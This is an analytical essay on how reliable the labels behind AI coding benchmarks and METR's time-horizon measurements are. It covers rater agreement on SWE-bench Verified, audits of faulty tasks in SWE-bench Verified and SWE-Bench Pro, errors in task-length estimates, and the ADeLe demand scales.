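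Raters in a third campaign also had low agreement on descriptions, but possibly not on tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) applied OpenAI's guidelines to 2,456 tasks in seven other programming languages. Its 68 annotators had one hour of training. Two of them rated each task independently, then reviewed each other's answers to settle on one label. A separate team checked that at least 80% of the labels for each language were accurate. The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* give an alpha of about 0.20 for descriptions and 0.64 for tests. Agreement on descriptions was almost the same as among OpenAI's developers. The value for tests may be too high if the released labels already include changes from the joint review.

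### What taking the highest rating does

Because the developers disagreed so often, the rule for combining their ratings has a large effect on the result. The released data can be used to estimate the results under other rules. According to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three developers accepted the description of about 1,049 tasks, all three rejected it for 61, and they were split on the other 589.

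To find out how many of the split tasks had one flag and how many had two, one can work backwards from alpha. In a split task, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so the observed disagreement is

Do = (589 / 1,699) × (2 / 3) = 0.231

Since alpha is 1 − Do / De, a value of 0.24 implies an expected disagreement of

De = 0.231 / (1 − 0.24) = 0.304

For yes-or-no ratings, De is very nearly 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings that are flags. Solving for p gives 0.187, or about 953 flags among the 5,097 ratings. The 61 unanimous rejections account for 183 of these flags, which leaves 770 for the 589 split tasks. About 181 of the split tasks therefore have two flags and 408 have one.

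The same calculation for tests, with about 660 unanimous acceptances, 321 unanimous rejections and an alpha of 0.41, completes the table.

| Rule | Descriptions flagged | Tests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three raters (OpenAI's rule) | 38% | 61% |
| One rater, on average | 19% | 39% |
| At least two of three raters | 14% | 38% |
| All three raters | 4% | 19% |

OpenAI's rule thus flagged nearly three times as many descriptions as a majority vote would have. About 63% of the flagged descriptions had been acceptable to two of the three developers. (If the correct alpha is 0.21 rather than 0.24, a majority would have flagged only about 12% of descriptions.) The 38.3% figure is therefore the share of SWE-bench issues to which at least one of three developers objected, not the share that are unclear. Under the same rule, adding a fourth developer could only have raised it.

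For a given share of flagged descriptions, the rule removes more tasks when the developers agree less. At the share they flagged, it would have removed 19% of the tasks if they had always agreed and 46% if they had flagged at random. The actual figure is closer to 46%.

The rule was still a reasonable choice for OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI had more than three times as many candidate tasks as it needed, so losing a sound task did little harm, while a faulty task would have distorted every model's score. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous. The filter also made the benchmark less like ordinary programming work, where requests are often vague, as Brand and Denain point out.

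If all three raters miss a fault, even the strictest rule will not exclude the task. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two of the researchers reviewed every task with a unanimous verdict to check whether the raters had accepted a description whose essential information is behind an external link, or tests that require an exact error message the description never gives. For example, one Django issue asks for readable error messages in certain commands, and the test checks the exact wording of one of them.

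They removed 34 tasks from the description data and 148 from the test data. The 148 are about 22% of the tasks whose tests all three developers had accepted, although OpenAI's instructions had listed unmentioned error messages as one of the most common problems. The two researchers may have disagreed on a few of the removed tasks, but there cannot have been many, because their kappa was 0.93.

That value is notably higher than the 0.41 for OpenAI's test ratings. Asking whether a test requires a message that the description omits is much narrower than asking whether the test would accept all reasonable solutions. Two colleagues who defined the mistakes together will also agree more easily than 93 outside developers. Still, the difference suggests that benchmark builders could improve agreement by replacing a broad rating with several specific checks.

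### Automated labels

After their experience with manual rating, Oliva and colleagues built a tool, also called SPICE, that has a language model rate each task three times and takes the majority verdict. They estimate that rating 1,000 tasks costs about $5 with the tool and about $100,000 with human raters. On 110 of OpenAI's tasks, the best versions of the tool agreed with the majority of the human raters on 87.3% of descriptions and 68.5% of tests.

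Much of that match could arise because most tasks pass. If the majority flagged 14% of descriptions and 38% of tests in this sample, as in the full set, a program that approved everything would match 86% of the description labels and 62% of the test labels. The sample had a more even mix of projects than the full set, so these baselines are approximate.

Oliva and colleagues also had members of their rating team review the tool's labels on 48 tasks. The reviewers agreed with 93.5% of the labels for descriptions and 60% of those for tests. However, they read the tool's label and explanation before giving their opinion, which makes it easier to agree than if they had rated the tasks independently.

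The apparent accuracy of such a tool also depends on how the human ratings are combined. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with OpenAI's labels for descriptions, but used the highest of the three ratings for each. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 69%, and the SPICE prompt reached 66%. Approving every description would have given about 62%. When the judges flagged a description, at least one developer had usually flagged it too, but even the best setup found only 40% of the descriptions that developers had flagged. This is unsurprising if most of those had been flagged by only one developer. The model and the sample differed from those in the SPICE study, so using the highest rating is probably not the only reason accuracy was lower.

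Some evidence suggests that the human ratings contain useful information despite the low agreement. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a tool that learned from the unanimous ratings and then filtered 5,000 tasks for training a small coding model. The model solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on solutions to the remaining tasks, compared with 54.4% when trained on solutions to all the tasks, which were more than twice as many. However, the same developers' ratings had been used to filter SWE-bench Verified, so the filtered training tasks may simply have been more like the test.

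### Faults in the verified tasks

Estimates of how many faulty tasks remain in SWE-bench Verified differ widely. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated the share at 5 to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If this 35% rate holds for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. The share rises to 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

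OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 in all:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution need not share. One test from the pylint project imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions.
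- In 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One change to the sympy project fixed three separate issues, but the model saw the description of only one.
- Seven tasks had other faults.

Under the 2024 rule, all 82 tasks must have received three ratings of 0 or 1 on both scales.

OpenAI's 59.4% is higher than Brand and Denain's 5 to 10% mostly because it covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, while theirs is an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks it found faulty are 16% of all 500. Two studies that examined every task allow a more direct comparison. *PAIChecker* (2026) looked for tasks in which the project's original code change does not match the issue, for example because it also fixes other bugs or only solves part of the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to look for tests that would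 reject a reasonable correct solution.

| Study | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading systems all failed | 14 (35%) | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 (59%) | At least 16% |
| *PAIChecker* | All 500 | 68 | 14% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

Unfair tests cause failures, so auditors can find faults efficiently by checking the tasks that models fail. But faults will be much more common among these tasks than in the whole benchmark, so they are a poor basis for estimating the benchmark's overall share of faulty tasks. In the study by Aggarwal and Hu, the AI judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of 30 leading systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

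On the other hand, this method probably undercounts faulty tasks, because nobody looks at tasks that models pass. Models can pass unfair tests if they have seen the answer in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes.

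Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of their hard tasks, and OpenAI found faults in 59% of its own. The way the tasks were selected does not explain this difference. If anything, Brand and Denain should have found the higher share, since they looked only at tasks that all five systems had failed, while o3 solved some of OpenAI's 138 tasks part of the time. The reviewers must have judged differently, or some must have noticed faults that others missed. Brand and Denain describe their standard as very strict. They counted one task as faulty because its description mentioned negative hours but its tests also checked negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu told their AI judges to treat related inputs of this kind as fair.

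However, OpenAI had at least six people review each task, and six people will notice more hidden requirements than one or two. Reviewers can also differ on whether a programmer should be able to infer a detail from a project's conventions. Brand and Denain say that relying more on such conventions would bring their estimate closer to 5%. Separating these explanations would require comparing both teams' verdicts on the same tasks.

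Aggarwal and Hu's higher figure comes from AI judges, but they tested those judges more thoroughly than most human raters are tested. The two judges rated tasks from 1 to 4, and a task counted as unfair only if both gave it a 3 or 4. They flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had identified as unfair, and 4% of the tasks that human raters had approved and nearly all systems had solved. Agreement was high on these clear cases, with a kappa of 0.82, but fell to 0.61 on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, which includes many borderline tasks.

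Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had an AI model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks so that other reasonable solutions could pass. When they reran 2,186 solutions that had originally failed, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, but does not prove that every solution that passed is correct. If they all were correct, each of the 30 leading systems would have solved between 33 and 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would have changed rank.

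### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, after the audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

The engineers in that audit called 249 of the 286 suspect tasks broken. The automated filter had selected these tasks partly on the basis of models' attempts at them. OpenAI also had AI agents investigate each task in its working environment, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 to be broken. The engineers found multiple faults in the same task more often than the agents did. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks in the whole benchmark are broken.

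The selection of tasks also affects this estimate. The published shares, 27.4% and 34.1%, are the numbers of broken tasks divided by all 731 tasks, which treats the 445 that the filter did not select as sound. If the filter missed any broken tasks, the true share is higher. The estimate could also be too high, because reviewers who see only suspect tasks may come to expect faults. The engineers judged 87% of the suspect tasks to be broken. They had to form their own opinion before reading the pipeline's analysis, but OpenAI does not mention giving them any unsuspected tasks for comparison. Mixing in a random sample of the other tasks would have shown how many faults the filter missed and how readily the engineers found fault with ordinary tasks.

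Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges rated all 731 tasks and flagged 258, or 35%. This is close to the engineers' figure, but it covers only tasks with overly strict tests, while OpenAI also counted tasks with misleading descriptions or overly weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often their judges wrongly flagged tasks in this benchmark.

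An audit of failures is most likely to miss weak tests, because they let wrong solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Weak tests were among the most common problems. For example, one task asks for a way to register with an invitation but without an email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In OpenAI's audit, by contrast, weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' most common complaint for 4.1%.

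SWE-bench Verified also has tests that are too easy to pass, and the 2024 ratings were not designed to detect them. The rating scale for tests mainly measured whether they would reject valid solutions, and raters could report tests that were too easy to pass only as another major problem. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of leading systems' solutions that the original tests had accepted.

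Models can pass many tasks that reviewers consider broken. By the time of the audit, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers had called 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 others, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what strict tests required, or remembered the original fix. Broken tasks can thus raise or lower a model's score, and counting them does not show which effect is larger.

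## METR's ratings of task length and messiness

OpenAI used the time estimates for SWE-bench only to sort tasks into groups. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses the time a task takes people as the scale on which it measures every model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

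P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour one, using the average slope for these tasks from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

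The horizontal axis of the curve is task length. Item response theory infers an item's difficulty from the models' results, but METR sets each task's length beforehand, so any error in the lengths carries over into the time horizons.

### Measured and estimated lengths

The original tasks came from three collections, and METR set their lengths in different ways.

| Collection | Tasks | Length | Source of the length |
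|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps, such as choosing the right file) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees, with three or four timings per task |
| HCAST (varied software tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Timed contractors, or researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 7 | 8 hours each | Fixed time limit |

The contractors had about five years' experience on average and worked with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of the RE-Bench tasks was set at eight hours rather than measured. Contractors had that long to do as well as they could, and a model passes if it matches their average score.

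Estimates have since become more common. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that tasks typically had about four human attempts, and that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates because METR had no usable timings. The share was about 12% in the original set.

The longest tasks depend most on estimates. METR had timings for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The new set has five RE-Bench tasks, and if these are the five with timings, METR has not timed anyone completing a task longer than eight hours.

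### How much the times vary

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated the errors in both timings and estimates of task length. For tasks that several people had completed, about 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR approximated by the average of the timings. For other tasks, which had an estimate and later timings, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at four hours might well take one hour or 16. Barry, who wrote the note, reports in an online comment a colleague's finding that, for some tasks, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the average measured time.

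The note describes the errors as proportional and gives their size on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one timing and 1.05 for one estimate. From these values one can work out how much repeated timings help:

| Source of the length | 80% of lengths fall within a factor of |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful timing | 2.7 |
| Average of two successful timings | 2.0 |
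| Average of four successful timings | 1.6 |

One estimate is thus not much worse than one timing, but the average of several timings is far better than either. This comparison may make the estimates look better than they are, because METR could check them only on tasks that someone had completed. METR relies on estimates mainly for tasks that nobody attempted or completed, which may be harder to judge.

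Errors of this size matter more when tasks are closer in length, because any reliability coefficient depends on the range of what is being measured. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If their true lengths were evenly spread over that range on a logarithmic scale, single estimates would have a reliability of about 0.87. Among tasks between two and 30 hours long, the same estimates would have a reliability of only about 0.36. It is easy to tell a one-minute task from a one-day task using these estimates, but hard to tell which of two long tasks is longer.

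### From timings to one length

METR combines the successful timings of a task by taking their geometric mean. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the times are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and because it better predicts models' success. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that using arithmetic means would raise the average task length by about 25%.

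Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect. People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR excluded the failures when it calculated task lengths. Kwa and colleagues say it did so because estimating how people's chances of success grow with time would have taken many more attempts, and because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task that would earn them more.

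METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects to this practice and points out that most contractors also had to stop at about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for failed attempts, and models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

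The length of a task also depends on who attempts it. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects on four real issues. The maintainers needed 5 to 20 minutes per issue. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and one of their solutions was not good enough to accept. The contractors' times predicted models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. Models failed all 30 attempts at one issue that took a maintainer less than five minutes and involved writing simple comments in ten files. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project.

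### How mislabelled times change a trend

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, using the time ranges that OpenAI's annotators chose. With these ranges, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models released in 2024. They think the difference may arise because the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

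METR needed a single length for each task to calculate a horizon, so it used the geometric mean of the two ends of the task's range. "Under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes, and "one to four hours" became two hours. METR then timed contractors on six of the tasks. Four tasks from the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times the assigned length. Two tasks from the range of one to four hours took about as long as their assigned length.

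This matters for a growth rate. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 10 minutes and another, released a year later, has a true horizon of 160 minutes. The horizon has grown 16-fold, or doubled four times, in 12 months.

| Error in the labels | Earlier model | Later model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 160 min | 16-fold | 3 months |
| All tasks labelled at half their length | 5 min | 80 min | 16-fold | 3 months |
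| Short tasks labelled at a quarter of their length | 2.5 min | 160 min | 64-fold | 2 months |
| Long tasks labelled at half their length | 10 min | 80 min | 8-fold | 4 months |

If every task-length estimate is off by the same factor, the error cancels out when one horizon is divided by the other. If the factor differs between short and long tasks, the error changes the measured growth rate, even though the models' performance is unchanged.

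The SWE-bench labels have the error in the third row, and the time horizons differ accordingly. Claude 3 Opus, one of the weaker models, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. o1, the strongest of the six models compared, had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about 62-fold with the SWE-bench labels and about 6-fold on METR's tasks.

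A rough calculation suggests that the labels could explain the whole difference in doubling times. By the labels, the longer tasks that METR timed take 31 times as long as the shortest ones, but the contractors took only four times as long on them. Since 31-fold growth is about five doublings and fourfold growth is two, each doubling on the labels corresponds to about 0.4 doublings in measured time. If this held across the scale, a horizon that doubles every 70 days on the labels would double about every 173 days in measured time, which is even slower than on METR's own tasks. But METR timed only six tasks, which is far too few for a precise correction, and none of them were labeled as taking 15 minutes to an hour, as more than half of SWE-bench Verified is.

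The annotators may still have been right. OpenAI had asked them about an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while METR's contractors were new to it. Learning the code adds proportionally more time to a short task than to a long one. If it takes half an hour, a four-minute fix becomes a 34-minute task, but a two-hour fix takes only a quarter longer. Labels can therefore be accurate for one group and still distort a trend when researchers apply them to another. METR's choice of 3.9 minutes to represent the shortest range added to the error, although even 15 minutes would have been less than half the measured average.

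### How robust the main trend is

METR's main trend is less sensitive to this kind of error because it covers a much wider range of lengths. If the labels at one end of the scale are too high or too low by a factor of four compared with those at the other end, the measured increase gains or loses two doublings. That changes the growth rate by half over a 16-fold increase, which has only four doublings, but by about 15% over a 10,000-fold increase. In its January note, METR argued on similar grounds that errors related to task length would not affect the long-run doubling time much. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, warns in the same note that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a systematic error in estimating their lengths could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

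For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the time estimates of 26. The long-run trend held, with the doubling time since 2019 staying at 196 days, although METR did not retest the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023, however, fell from 165 to 131 days, as the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different mix of tasks, so we can't tell from the revision how much the new time estimates contributed.

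ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

The public data lack the information needed to test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, those contractors would have finished them sooner than the contractors who did the easy tasks would have. The labels for long tasks would then be too short, as in the last row of the example, and METR would have underestimated the rate of progress. Leaving out failed attempts biases the estimate in the same direction, since it shortens the labels for long tasks the most.

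### Horizons of recent models

For the strongest models, random errors in the lengths probably have the opposite effect. The tasks with the longest labels include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, because overestimates push tasks into that group. A model that completes such a task gets credit for more hours of work than it has done. The March note examined this and other sources of uncertainty, often using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours.

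| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |

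To estimate the effect of errors in task lengths, METR added increasingly large random errors to the lengths and recalculated the horizons each time. It then extrapolated the trend back to zero error. With METR's standard curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a version that uses the same slope for every model, the correction was only 6%, but the result was almost the same, at 7 hours 51 minutes.

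The agreement is encouraging, but METR warns against relying on these numbers. When it added about as much error as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. METR's published confidence intervals are already wide, and they do not include errors in the task lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and does not take the figure of 12 hours literally, partly because the lengths of long tasks are more often guesses.

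Since May 2026, METR has considered measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new evaluation. The evaluation adds tasks with much longer estimated times and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, so METR will probably have to rely on estimates even more as models improve.

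### Length and difficulty for models

Even perfectly accurate times would measure how hard tasks are for people, and models find some tasks much harder than others of the same length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that ignoring this variation makes METR's horizons at 80% success about ten times too long but hardly affects forecasts of when models will reach a given level.

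Average success across models falls quite steadily with task length over the whole range. However, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty for models, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

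Recordings of METR's contractors offer a possible explanation. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Such work adds minutes to a task without making it much harder for a model.

A change that slows people down can help a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of research files, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the report was called "ARA", so the model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

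### The messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues suspected that their tasks were tidier than real work and that models would do worse on untidy ones. They defined 16 yes-or-no factors, rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on each, and added up the yeses to give every task a messiness score from 0 to 16. The factors include whether:

- the task comes from a real-life problem that nobody has simplified
- it requires careful use of a resource that runs out, such as a limited number of guesses
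- a mistake can permanently lower the score
- the environment changes even if the model does nothing
- the task requires real-time coordination
- the model has no ready-made way to check its answer
- an unusual constraint makes the situation new

Two METR contractors and one researcher supplied the ratings. Kwa and colleagues do not report how closely the three agreed. Agreement probably varied between factors, because some are close to matters of fact and others require a lot of judgement. For one factor, a rater can look up whether a program does all the scoring, but for another, they have to judge whether someone weaker than 80% of people with a background in the field would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task.

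The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues say that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even METR's messiest tasks are therefore less messy than much real work.

Models did worse on messier HCAST tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each additional point on the messiness scale lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. The trend over time was nevertheless similar for both halves of the scale. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that models are improving only on tidy tasks, but it is weak evidence about tasks with messiness scores of 9 or more.

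Several problems with the ratings make the 8-point effect uncertain. Random errors in the messiness scores would make the effect look smaller than it is. The reported relationship corresponds to a correlation of about −0.50. If the scores had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation without those errors would be about −0.65. The size of the correction can't be determined without an agreement figure.

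Other problems could make the effect of messiness look too large. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them, and they warn that this exaggerates the relationship. Messier tasks also tend to be longer. Because the task lengths contain errors, adjusting for them removes only part of the effect of length, and the rest may be wrongly attributed to messiness.

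A later analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, examined in more detail what makes METR's tasks hard for models. It used GPT-5.4 to explore each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rate it on about 25 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the model can check how well it is doing with little effort and whether known approaches are enough to solve the task. It then compared the ratings with how much better or worse four recent models had done than each task's length would predict.

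The three factors that the author had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other factors, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

The author called this mostly a null result and suspected the ratings were one cause. GPT-5.4's answers had seemed reasonable in a limited spot check, but some factors were only vaguely defined, and the author did not always understand a task well enough to judge the rating. Yes-or-no answers may also have been too crude for properties that come in degrees. It is therefore unclear whether these properties have little effect on models' performance or GPT-5.4 rated them badly. Having people independently rate a sample of the same tasks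 would help separate the two explanations and show which definitions are too vague for raters to agree on.

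## Rating what a question demands: the 18 ADeLe scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They also compared a sample of GPT-4o's ratings with people's. The LessWrong analysis of METR's tasks, a much smaller project, relied on a language model's ratings that its author had only spot-checked.

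A single difficulty rating does not show why a question is hard. One question may require specialist knowledge, another a long chain of logic, and a third ten simple sums that all have to be right. Each ADeLe scale rates one such demand. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, social and formal sciences and of everyday life. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder without calling for more ability. Volume reflects how long the question takes, and atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a nineteenth value, unguessability, which needs no rater because a program calculates it from the number of answer choices.

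The scale for quantitative reasoning, for example, rates how far a question requires someone to "work with and reason about quantities, numbers, and numerical relationships". Its six levels run from 0, for questions that require no such reasoning, to 5+, for the most demanding ones, and the rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. A question can rate high on one scale and 0 on another. In a well-known psychological test, someone moves a girl's marble without her seeing, so she looks for it where she left it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that predicting where she will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

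For each question and scale, GPT-4o received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole collection.

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to describe both benchmarks and models. They found, for instance, that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they select the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale, fit a logistic curve to the model's results, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on the natural sciences scale.

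### One person in ten for each level

Zhou and colleagues wanted a 4 to represent a comparable demand on every scale. They began with the knowledge scales, whose levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From data on how many people reach each stage, they concluded that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is everyone at level 1, one person in ten at level 2 and one in 100 at level 3. They used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

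The paper also defines the levels more formally. A question is at level l if at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would contain someone who answers it correctly. (The paper assigns the highest l that meets this condition, but larger groups always meet it more easily, so only the lowest makes sense.) If a share p of people can answer the question, a group of n people contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.95 gives the range of p for each level.

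| Level | Size of group | Share who can answer, formal version | Share who can answer, rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more | – |
| 1 | 10 | 26–95% | Everyone |
| 2 | 100 | 3–26% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3–3% | 1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03–0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | Under 0.03% | 0.01% or less |

The two versions fit together well from level 2 upwards, but the ratings probably do not follow them. One question is how long a 4 by 6 centimetre picture becomes when enlarged to a width of 10 centimetres. Both people and GPT-4o gave it a 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which implies that at most a quarter of people can answer it. That seems low for school arithmetic. The rule also does not specify who the people are, and a question about organic chemistry would have very different levels for chemistry students and for adults in general.

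Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement, without testing the questions on people. Angoff judges estimate what share of a group can answer a question, and even teachers who knew the candidates personally were not very accurate at this.

### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Zhou and colleagues go further and describe the levels as a ratio scale, meaning that the scale has a true zero and a 4 is twice as much as a 2. Length in metres is a ratio scale, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

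Raters see only a series of descriptions in order of increasing demand. They don't judge how far apart two levels are or whether one is double another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics present an ordinal scale, but say that researchers usually treat such scales as interval or ratio scales when they have five or more levels. That convention makes calculations easier, but it doesn't establish the distances between levels.

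Even if raters followed the anchoring rule perfectly, the levels would not form a ratio scale in the intended sense, with level 4 twice level 2. Correct answers become ten times rarer with each level, so they are 100 times rarer at level 4 than at level 2. Counting factors of ten does not give a ratio of two either. By the rule of thumb, everyone can answer a question at level 1, so level 2 is one factor of ten from that point and level 4 is three, a ratio of three to one.

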